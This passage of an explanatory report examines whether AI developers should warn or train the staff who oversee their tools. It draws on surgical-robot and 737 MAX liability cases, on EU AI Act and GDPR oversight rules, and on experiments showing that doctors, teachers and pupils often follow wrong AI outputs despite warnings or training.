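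Bildsten and the hospital settled. The jury then cleared Intuitive, finding that it had not been negligent in warning or instructing the surgeon. On appeal, Taylor's widow argued that the judge should have told the jurors that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

Intuitive relied on the *learned intermediary doctrine*, under which manufacturers of drugs and medical devices can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. The doctor knows both the product and the patient, decides whether the treatment is suitable, and tells the patient what they need to know. Intuitive argued that its warning to Bildsten also met any duty to warn the hospital.

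In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court rejected the argument that the manufacturer of a surgical robot need only warn the doctor. It is not a doctor's job to pass the manufacturer's warnings on to the hospital, and the hospital needs to know the risks to set sensible conditions on which surgeons may use the robot. The court compared the hospital to an airline, which needs a copy of the aircraft manual as well as the pilots. It ordered a new trial and held that the jury must judge the adequacy of the warnings under *strict liability*, which means that a manufacturer cannot defend an inadequate warning by showing that it took reasonable care.

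Taylor's side argued in the trial court that Intuitive had a duty to train, but did not raise the point before the Supreme Court, so the ruling does not settle it. Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital but thought only the hospital could sue if it failed to do so. She noted that the family had already settled with the hospital over its decision to clear the surgeon to operate.

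Bildsten, the surgeon, had received the warnings and went ahead anyway, and the court accepted that a jury might treat his negligence as the real cause of the injury. Repeating the warnings to him might not have changed much, but a hospital that knew about them could have barred patients like Taylor from a surgeon's first unsupervised operations. Similarly, a benefits office that knows about the payday fault can make the payslip check compulsory.

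Lawyers who defend manufacturers disliked the ruling. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called it a significant and unwarranted expansion of the law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster called it an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. A law-firm note on JD Supra suggested that the ruling may apply to any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries, not only makers of medical devices. That reading would cover many AI tools that employers buy for their staff to use.

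With office software, the opposite problem may well occur. The software company sends its documents to the benefits office's purchasing team, and the reviewers never see them. Minnesota's rule covers this better than Washington's reasoning because it extends the duty to warn to all reasonably foreseeable users. A long list of limitations with the payday fault somewhere in it would probably fail Minnesota's test for an adequate warning.

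### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Pilots who move to a new version of an airliner need training in how it differs from the old one. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the level of training, from A to E. Level A can mean reading highlighted pages of a manual. Level B covers lectures, slides and computer courses, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

A 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee says Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 NG to need only Level B training, which requires no simulator, to fly its successor, the 737 MAX. Simulators were scarce and training in them was expensive for airlines, so Boeing used the promise of avoiding it to sell the aircraft. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the two models interchangeably.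 It also agreed to refund training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required a longer course or a simulator. The committee estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, counting aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy and assuming that the requirement would have triggered the $1 million payments.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, staff worried that presenting MCAS as new could mean more certification work and training, and agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

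In March 2016 Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The FAA official who gave permission did not know that Boeing managers had approved a redesign earlier that day that let MCAS act at lower speeds. The manual also described a light that would warn pilots when two sensors disagreed, but the light did not work on most of the aircraft.

FAA specialists argued in 2015 that several other new systems might need simulator training, but in August 2016 the agency chose Level B training, which it estimated pilots could finish in about two hours. The next year, one airline considered holding its own simulator sessions, but Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked the airline out of it. He wrote that Boeing did not see what the airline would gain from a three-hour session.

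A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, faulty sensor data had set off MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. After the House committee's report, AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported that US, Canadian and EU regulators were expected to require this training before the aircraft flew again, including for pilots experienced on older 737s. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 in response to the crashes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

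Two former heads of the MAX programme told House investigators that the aim of keeping pilot training at Level B was about safety, because pilots who fly both models on the same day are safer if the planes handle alike. That argument is reasonable, and a machine that truly needs less training is better. But cost comes up repeatedly in Boeing's internal records. The committee said it was hard to know whether Boeing had deliberately deceived people or judged badly.

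The crashes show the danger of letting the seller and its customers decide how much training users get. The airline that wanted more training dropped the idea on the advice of Boeing, which had a financial reason to discourage it and test results that the airline had not seen. But the crashes do not prove that manufacturers should have to train users, because Boeing also failed at the more basic duty to warn. It left MCAS out of the manual altogether, which would be hard to defend even under Minnesota's narrow rule.

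### How well the comparison fits AI

A developer can replace the model inside an AI tool while customers are using it, whereas Prokop's SR22 was the same aircraft when he crashed as when he bought it. This strengthens the case for a duty that continues after the sale, because only the developer knows what it changed. Pilots who knew the 737 NG had no reason to expect MCAS on the 737 MAX. But frequent changes also make it less practical to require developers to train everyone to proficiency, since they might have to retrain every customer after each update. Prompt, specific notice of what has changed would be cheaper and reach more people.

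The answer also depends on how varied a system's uses are. Cirrus knew what its customers would do with an SR22. The firm that rents out the language model beneath the benefits tool cannot know what each customer will use it for, and any training it gave the reviewers would be too general to help them. The software company is much closer to Cirrus, because it sells a tool for one job to one kind of user and knows of at least one specific fault. But staff who use a general-purpose model directly may have nobody in the chain who has tested it on their task, so they may need practice more than anyone. A supplier that advertises a general model for checking benefit claims should not be able to excuse itself by saying that it could not foresee that use.

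Prokop had a pilot's licence and Bildsten had 15 years' experience of operating on prostates, and the courts' rules rely on expertise of this kind. The Minnesota Court of Appeals even doubted that Cirrus had to warn Prokop at all, since suppliers generally need not warn people who know or should know of a danger. A benefits reviewer may be an expert on claims, but probably has no qualification in judging a model's output. An AI developer could argue that everybody knows AI makes mistakes, which is true in general, but no reviewer will know about the extra payday unless someone tells them.

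Training also matters more when people have little time to act. Prokop had only seconds and could not have looked up the answer, which is why practice in the air was so important. A claims reviewer can keep a page of instructions open on the desk. School staff who receive a weapons alert, as at Kenwood High School, are closer to Prokop's situation, so a written warning will help them less.

These cases are a poor guide to who can sue. Both concerned physical injury, and the general rule on suppliers that Minnesota follows covers physical harm caused by a tangible object. A family that loses a benefit payment suffers a financial loss, so whether it can recover depends on other rules, some of which treat software differently.

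### Should developers have to train?

One argument for a duty to train is that the developer has the test results and can build exercises from the system's real failures once, then reuse them for every customer. Some skills also cannot be learned by reading. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that pilots should have experienced MCAS and its failures in training, so that they could form an accurate idea of how it worked. Developers also have an incentive to play down the need for training. The FAA's specialists noted in 2015 that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal pilot training because of the cost to their customers. An AI company that says staff need two days of practice may well lose the sale to one that says they can start immediately.

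The main argument against a duty to train is that a developer does not control the workplace. If it were liable whenever a trained person made a mistake, it would be paying for the employer's decisions. The duty could also discourage training. AVweb's *Cirrus Decision*, the aviation magazine's comment on the appeal ruling, argued that makers face a dilemma if offering extra safety training makes them liable. Some would respond by offering only a manual. A small software company might not be able to afford trainers for every council that buys a licence.

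A general duty to train every user to proficiency would therefore be too demanding for developers, but the Minnesota rule is too lenient. Developers should at least have to warn both the employer and the staff who operate the system, and be liable in tort if they promise safety training and don't provide it. Where written material is clearly not enough, they should also have to supply practice cases based on known failures. The employer can run the practice sessions, since it can require staff to attend.

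The FAA's scale would be a useful model for deciding when reading is enough, because it bases the amount of training on how much a new system differs from what the user already knows. The 737 MAX exposed the scale's weakness, which is that the regulator's decision depended on the quality of the information Boeing gave it. Whoever sets the training level for an AI tool would need to see the developer's test results before the sales team promises that no training is necessary.

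## When is someone competent to oversee an AI system?

How much training a person needs depends on what they must be able to do afterwards. For high-risk systems, Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five abilities. The test under EU data protection law, California's privacy rules and an EU directive on app-based work is whether a person played a real part in the decision. Under all four, that person is expected to understand the system's output and have the power to reject it. None specifies how long a proper check should take.

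### The five abilities in the AI Act

| What an overseer should be able to do | What this means at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that an extra payday can set off a flag, and notice if flags on warehouse workers pile up |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Open the payslips even if the last thirty flags were right |
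| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or only a higher rank than a 70 |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Pay a claim that the tool has flagged |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halt all flagging while the software company looks for a fault |

The list of five abilities sets out what the developer must make possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent people but does not repeat the list, so the Act does not explicitly require any particular overseer to have all five abilities. An employer could still use the list to plan training. Training can teach a reviewer to understand the tool, read its scores and distrust it a little, but the employer has to give the reviewer permission to override it or switch it off.

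In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which TechDispatch quotes at length, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to make sure the machine is working. That person cannot check every step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A benefits reviewer can compare a flag with the payslips, but someone who oversees a prediction has no similar record to check. In the Basque Country, police and later judges have used a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. TechDispatch reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its output and were unsure how to use the scores in their decisions.

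### Two people for a biometric match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Under Article 12, the system's logs must identify those people and record when the search took place, which database the system used and which input produced the match. If a casino mistook a customer for a banned gambler and turned them away, an investigator could use the logs to find out who had confirmed the match.

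TechDispatch distinguishes between a sequential check, in which a second person reviews the first person's decision, and a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. A parallel check better fits the word "separately" in the Act and prevents the first person from influencing the second. The system can still influence both of them, since they see the same match on the screen.

The exception for police, border, migration and asylum work applies only if a legislator adopts it. But it covers the areas where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the people with the most to lose may get only one check.

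The Act has no such rule for benefits or credit. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, recommends that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects, such as the withdrawal of funds. The checklist is a self-assessment tool and is not binding.

### When does a person's part in a decision count?

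Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed. The EU's data protection authorities count the denial of a housing benefit as a legal effect.

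The Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making state that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies an automated result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much people are involved and at what stage.

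In *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA ruling, 7 December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered what happens when the automated part of a decision takes place at another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and a bank had refused the claimant a loan after receiving a poor score. The court held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person.

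According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal as the decision, companies could get around Article 22 and the applicant would lose protection. The court did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the law firm Michalsons, it sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

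The ruling gives a vendor a reason to care how competent its customers' staff are. The vendor has supplied information if loan officers weigh the score against other evidence and sometimes depart from it, but it may have made the decision if they almost always follow the score. A high agreement rate does not by itself show that overseers are careless. It matters more under Article 22, where the question is who really decided, because even a perfectly accurate score can determine the outcome. The ruling may not apply to every software company. SCHUFA calculated the scores itself and sent them to the bank, whereas the benefits office runs a bought tool on its own records, so the office is the more likely target of a complaint.

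Article 22 of the GDPR may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in another part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the amendment, according to a March assessment by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the GDPR, but talks with the European Parliament were to start only after Parliament had agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

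California's privacy regulator approved rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" on 24 July 2025, and they are expected to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not apply to a tool if a person is sufficiently involved.

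According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. National Law Review interprets the first condition as a requirement to train reviewers. A business can therefore reduce its compliance work by training its reviewers well. It could also try to do so by describing a token review as a real one, which the EU guidance is meant to prevent.

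The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms, to provide enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (Baldini, 2025) lists the directive with the GDPR and the AI Act among the EU laws that mandate human oversight. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

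| What the overseer needs | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR Article 22, with guidance | California | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Yes | Yes, as "competence" | Yes | Yes |
| Other evidence to compare | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Authority to change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Only as "necessary support" | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Only as sufficient staff |
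| Protection from reprisal | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Yes |

### What training cannot supply

People can have expertise without the power to act on it. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but more training for its members would have made no difference because, as TechDispatch notes, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

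Staff can also have the knowledge and formal power to override a system and still not use them. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. According to TechDispatch, the employees who were supposed to check the notices could in theory override them and understood enough to do so. Many passed them on without a proper review because management's targets rewarded the number of notices issued, not their accuracy.

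Overseers may also be afraid to override a system, because they may have to answer for it if the system turns out to have been right, while nobody is likely to blame them for agreeing with it. The EDPS checklist therefore recommends that the job description state that overseers may override the system. It also recommends giving them formal power to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic problem. At the benefits office, the eight agency workers are probably more exposed to reprisal than the twelve employees, since the office can ask the agency to replace them. TechDispatch lists stable contracts among the basic conditions for effective oversight, and agency placements are often not stable.

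Information about how an AI system works has to reach the organisation that runs it before anyone there can teach it to staff. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests asking developers what tools they give overseers for interpreting an output. A recruiter, for example, needs to know why a candidate got a low score to recognise a biased reason. But the maker of the underlying general-purpose model is only required to give the developer high-level documentation, which is less than it must prepare for the authorities. If the developer cannot find out why the model produced a score, recruiters won't learn the reason from a training course either.

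### Two hundred claims a day

Suppose a backlog leaves one reviewer at the benefits office with 200 flagged claims a day. A careful check takes four minutes, which covers reading the claim, opening the payslips, deciding and writing down the reason. Checking every claim this way would take 800 minutes, but an eight-hour day has only 480.

A careful check takes four minutes, so in 480 minutes without a break the reviewer could check 120 of the 200 claims, leaving 80 unchecked. If breaks and questions to the team leader take an hour, the reviewer can check 105, leaving 95. Checking all 200 in the remaining 420 minutes would allow about two minutes and six seconds for each, roughly half the time a careful check needs.

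Training could make the reviewer faster, but not fast enough, because 200 claims at three minutes each would still take ten hours. The four-minute figure is also too low if some claims are complicated. If 20 of the claims need 15 minutes each and the rest need four, the total rises to 17 hours.

If the reviewer stops payment on the last 95 claims because the tool flagged them, nobody has considered the evidence in those cases. The office would have trouble arguing that these decisions were not solely automated under Article 22, no matter how well trained the reviewer was or how much authority they had.

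The office can solve the problem by assigning two reviewers, since 800 minutes of work divided by 420 minutes per reviewer is about 1.9. It could also ask the consultancy to raise the score above which the tool flags a claim, but the tool would then miss some fraud. Checking only a sample would take less time, but TechDispatch warns that errors in the other cases may go unnoticed, and that reviewers often find the errors in the sample only after the harm is done. If most flags are wrong, adding reviewers is not the right remedy. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

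The checklist also recommends a maximum workload per shift, which here would be about 105 claims. Only the office can set this limit. The software company could help by stating in its instructions how long a proper check takes, because a customer comparing prices ought to know whether a tool needs one reviewer or two.

### Testing and recording competence

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a policy brief from the European think tank interface, proposes three levels of training based on role rather than seniority. Everyone in the organisation, including contractors, belongs at the baseline level (L0), which requires only a record of awareness training. People whose job requires them to use AI belong at the operational level (L1), for which the employer keeps records of training on the specific system and a written explanation of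 why it suits the role. People who operate or oversee a high-risk system belong at the oversight level (L2), which requires a documented competence assessment that the employer reviews at least once a year and whenever the system changes.

At the benefits office, a receptionist would be at L0 and a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot at L1. All twenty reviewers, including the eight from the agency, would be at L2. This goes further than Article 26 requires, but it makes sense because every reviewer can stop a family's payments.

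L2 depends on an assessment, and Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a validated way to measure AI literacy at work. Most existing tests are meant for students or the general public. The brief therefore advises against certificates for now, since they would make untested courses look rigorous. That objection is fair for a general certificate in AI literacy, but weaker for a test of whether a particular reviewer catches a particular tool's mistakes, which an office can measure directly.

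Airports already do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS checklist also recommends regularly planting anomalies for overseers of automated decisions and recording how accurately and quickly they respond, as long as the tests harm nobody. The benefits office could use old claims with known outcomes and keep them out of the payment system, so that no household loses money because of a test.

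A test of whether someone can oversee a tool that flags claims has to include correct flags as well as wrong ones. Otherwise a reviewer who clears every claim would get a perfect score. Suppose an office plants 20 wrong flags and 20 correct ones, and a reviewer rejects 18 of the wrong flags (90%) and upholds 17 of the correct ones (85%). Together, these results show that the reviewer is neither following the tool blindly nor ignoring it.

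Twenty cases, however, give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's ability. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 wrong flags, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. One round of testing can identify somebody who accepts nearly everything, but it cannot show that a reviewer who caught 18 is better than a colleague who caught 16. Pooling the results gives a more precise estimate for the whole office. If twenty reviewers of similar ability together catch 360 of 400 wrong flags, the interval narrows to roughly 87% to 93%.

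The office can also ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the tool's output. TechDispatch suggests this for non-urgent work because it makes automation bias easier to detect. The EDPS checklist adds periodic tests without the tool, which would show whether reviewers can still judge a claim on their own.

For routine work, the checklist recommends logging every override and auditing a sample of all decisions, for example 10%. A manager who dislikes overrides could use the log to find the reviewers who override the tool most often, which would discourage overrides. The office can reduce this risk by also recording whether each override later proved correct, and by auditing decisions that agreed with the tool as closely as those that overrode it.

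A useful file on each reviewer would contain their role, training, test results, written permission to override, and daily caseload. Caseload matters because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors at four minutes per claim may catch far fewer at two minutes. The office should therefore run the test at the pace of an ordinary working day.

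## Does training help staff catch the system's errors?

There is little good evidence that training helps people catch an AI system's errors. Only a few experiments have compared trained people with untrained people, and in most of those the training was just a short text or a brief overview. Trials with doctors and radiologists show that skilled people often follow wrong outputs, but not how much worse they would have done without training. Changes to what appears on the screen look promising, and in most workplaces the developer controls much of what appears there.

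### Experiments that vary the training

To measure the effect of training, researchers have to assign it at random and then give everyone a system that is sometimes wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did this with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a general introduction to it. All 36 then worked on eight maths puzzles while looking at ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong.

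The pupils who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers and the others 56%, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. But the pupils who had read the longer text also rejected 37% of the correct answers, against 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Counting both kinds of mistake, the pupils with training misjudged on average about 3.4 of the eight answers and those without it 3.0. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious of ChatGPT without helping them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

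Pupils spent only about four minutes on the training text, and they did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the control group did. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments with the opposite result. In 2021 Chiang and Yin found that people followed an AI system's mistakes less often after a short text warned them that it did worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel found that five minutes of reading about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

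Training can also make staff worse at catching errors. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business case on which the language model GPT-4 tended to mislead its users. Harvard Business School reports that consultants without AI answered correctly 84.5% of the time, those with GPT-4 70.6%, and those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts 60%. In MIT Sloan's account, Dell'Acqua explained that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. Teaching people to get more out of a tool may well make them trust it more. A vendor's introductory session could easily have the same effect, since its purpose is usually to get the customer using the product.

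The most encouraging result comes from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, tested in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). Pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot, and half the prompts the researchers suggested left out important information. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of these weak prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not attended. When they used a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final marks.

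Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so differences between the classes may explain part of the result. They also left out 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. Still, the contrast with the Estonian experiment suggests that practice may matter, because the French pupils practised checking answers while the Estonian pupils only read about it.

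None of these experiments trained employees on the system they use at work, with practice on its real failures and feedback on what they missed. The results are a reason to doubt that a short general course will protect anyone from a wrong output, but they are much weaker evidence against practice that the benefits office could build from its old claims.

### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

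A warning is the cheapest form of instruction, and it resembles what developers put in their instructions for use. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people. Participants pretended to be clinicians and sorted tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 images. It was wrong on all ten images of one kind, in which the two colours were fairly close in number, and right on the rest. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the system's suggestions.

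The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of image that the AI always got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
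| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but with no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's first experiment suggests that developers should report how often a system is wrong, although the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. In their second experiment, a general warning cut errors by almost half. In the third, the same warning had no significant benefit while the AI was on, but people who had read it did better once they were working alone. Vicente and Matute conclude that a simple message may not be enough and that more extensive or more noticeable measures may be necessary.

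People working without AI made very few mistakes, so this system could only do harm, unlike a tool that beats its users on most cases. But the experiments show that people can know a system makes mistakes and still fail to recognise one. In Experiment 1, the group that received no accuracy figures guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they followed its wrong suggestions more than any other group.

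Like the benefits office's system with its payday fault, the simulated AI was reliably wrong about one recognisable kind of case. The researchers never told participants which kind. The software company could tell the reviewers to "check the payslips when a month has an extra payday", which they can act on, unlike "AI can make mistakes". The specific warning would probably work better, but these experiments did not test it.

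### Three trials with doctors in Pakistan

Researchers in Pakistan have run three randomised trials with physicians who had all taken a course on AI. In each, the physicians worked through written cases, and graders scored their diagnostic reasoning as a percentage.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that randomly assigned trained physicians to use either a language model and their usual references or the references alone. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even trained users sometimes failed to benefit from its output.

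Comparing the physicians in Pakistan with those in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues cannot show how much of the large gain came from the course. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the earlier trial, in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Goh and colleagues did not test training, but their physicians also started from a much higher score than those in Pakistan, who scored 43% without AI and so had far more room to improve.

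In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when AI advice is wrong. Their 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

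Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. Only half the cases contained planted errors, so the errors probably lowered scores in those cases by more than these averages suggest.

As Sánchez notes, the trial neither measures the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. Everyone in it had taken the course, so it can't show how untrained physicians would have done. The course helped if they would have lost more than 14 points to the same errors, did nothing if they would have lost 14, and did harm if they would have lost fewer. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to the system's errors after 20 hours of training.

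The 14-point difference also combines two effects, being misled by wrong advice and being left without help. Even a physician who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice would have lacked the help that the other group received on those three cases. The researchers would have needed a third group working without ChatGPT to separate the two effects.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three. Half saw only the advice. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light colour for its advice on each case. The score was based on ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, but the 95% confidence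 interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be quite small.

A traffic light that changes from case to case shows people where to look, as well as reminding them to be careful. In effect, it gave the physicians a second opinion from three other models. This may work especially well on planted errors, because other models are unlikely to make a mistake that a researcher inserted by hand. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make it too, and the light would then be green. The trial also tested the light and the general accuracy figure together, so it cannot show whether the accuracy figure helped.

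These physicians had all taken a course, so the trial cannot show that cues work where training fails. The cues' effect may even have depended on the course, if it taught the physicians how to use a warning. To settle the question, a trial would need four groups, given training only, cues only, both or neither.

### Does experience protect people?

An employer might hope that staff who know their own job well will catch errors without much training in AI. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

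| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the beginners, yet they still got more than half of those cases wrong. The experiment exaggerates what would happen in a clinic, where a system would not be wrong 30% of the time and a mistake would have consequences. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies on clinical AI, also reports that experts and people confident in their own ability were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

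There is weaker evidence that knowledge of AI protects against errors. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance with AI less accurately. This is only a correlation, and it concerns self-assessment rather than error detection, but it is still a reason not to exempt confident users from tests.

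Experts can also miss errors when they have the information needed to spot them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a pupil's work. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. In one version four were correct, so the work deserved 8, and in the other only one was, so it deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

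Goulas and colleagues found that when a grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, they estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. The raw averages give about 14%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no reliable difference. The wrong grade itself was the larger problem, because it pulled teachers away from the fair mark whoever they thought had given it.

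The asymmetry is a concern for the benefits office because a fraud flag is a harsh judgement about someone. The teachers' answers to later questions suggest that they took severity as a sign of competence. If benefits reviewers do the same, they may question a flag less readily than a recommendation to pay, but it is not known whether they behave like teachers. Sánchez also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert, so the advice's labelled source does not always matter.

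Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI grade. The research paper is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. Megalokonomou told the school that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that training has to show people when their own judgement is likely to fail. The researchers are developing such a course but have not yet published evidence that it works.

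Employers who rely on experienced staff also have to preserve their skills. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres adopted an AI detection tool. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study had no comparison group, so other changes over those months could explain the fall. If the tool was the cause, an organisation could lose the skill it relies on to catch the tool's mistakes.

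### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

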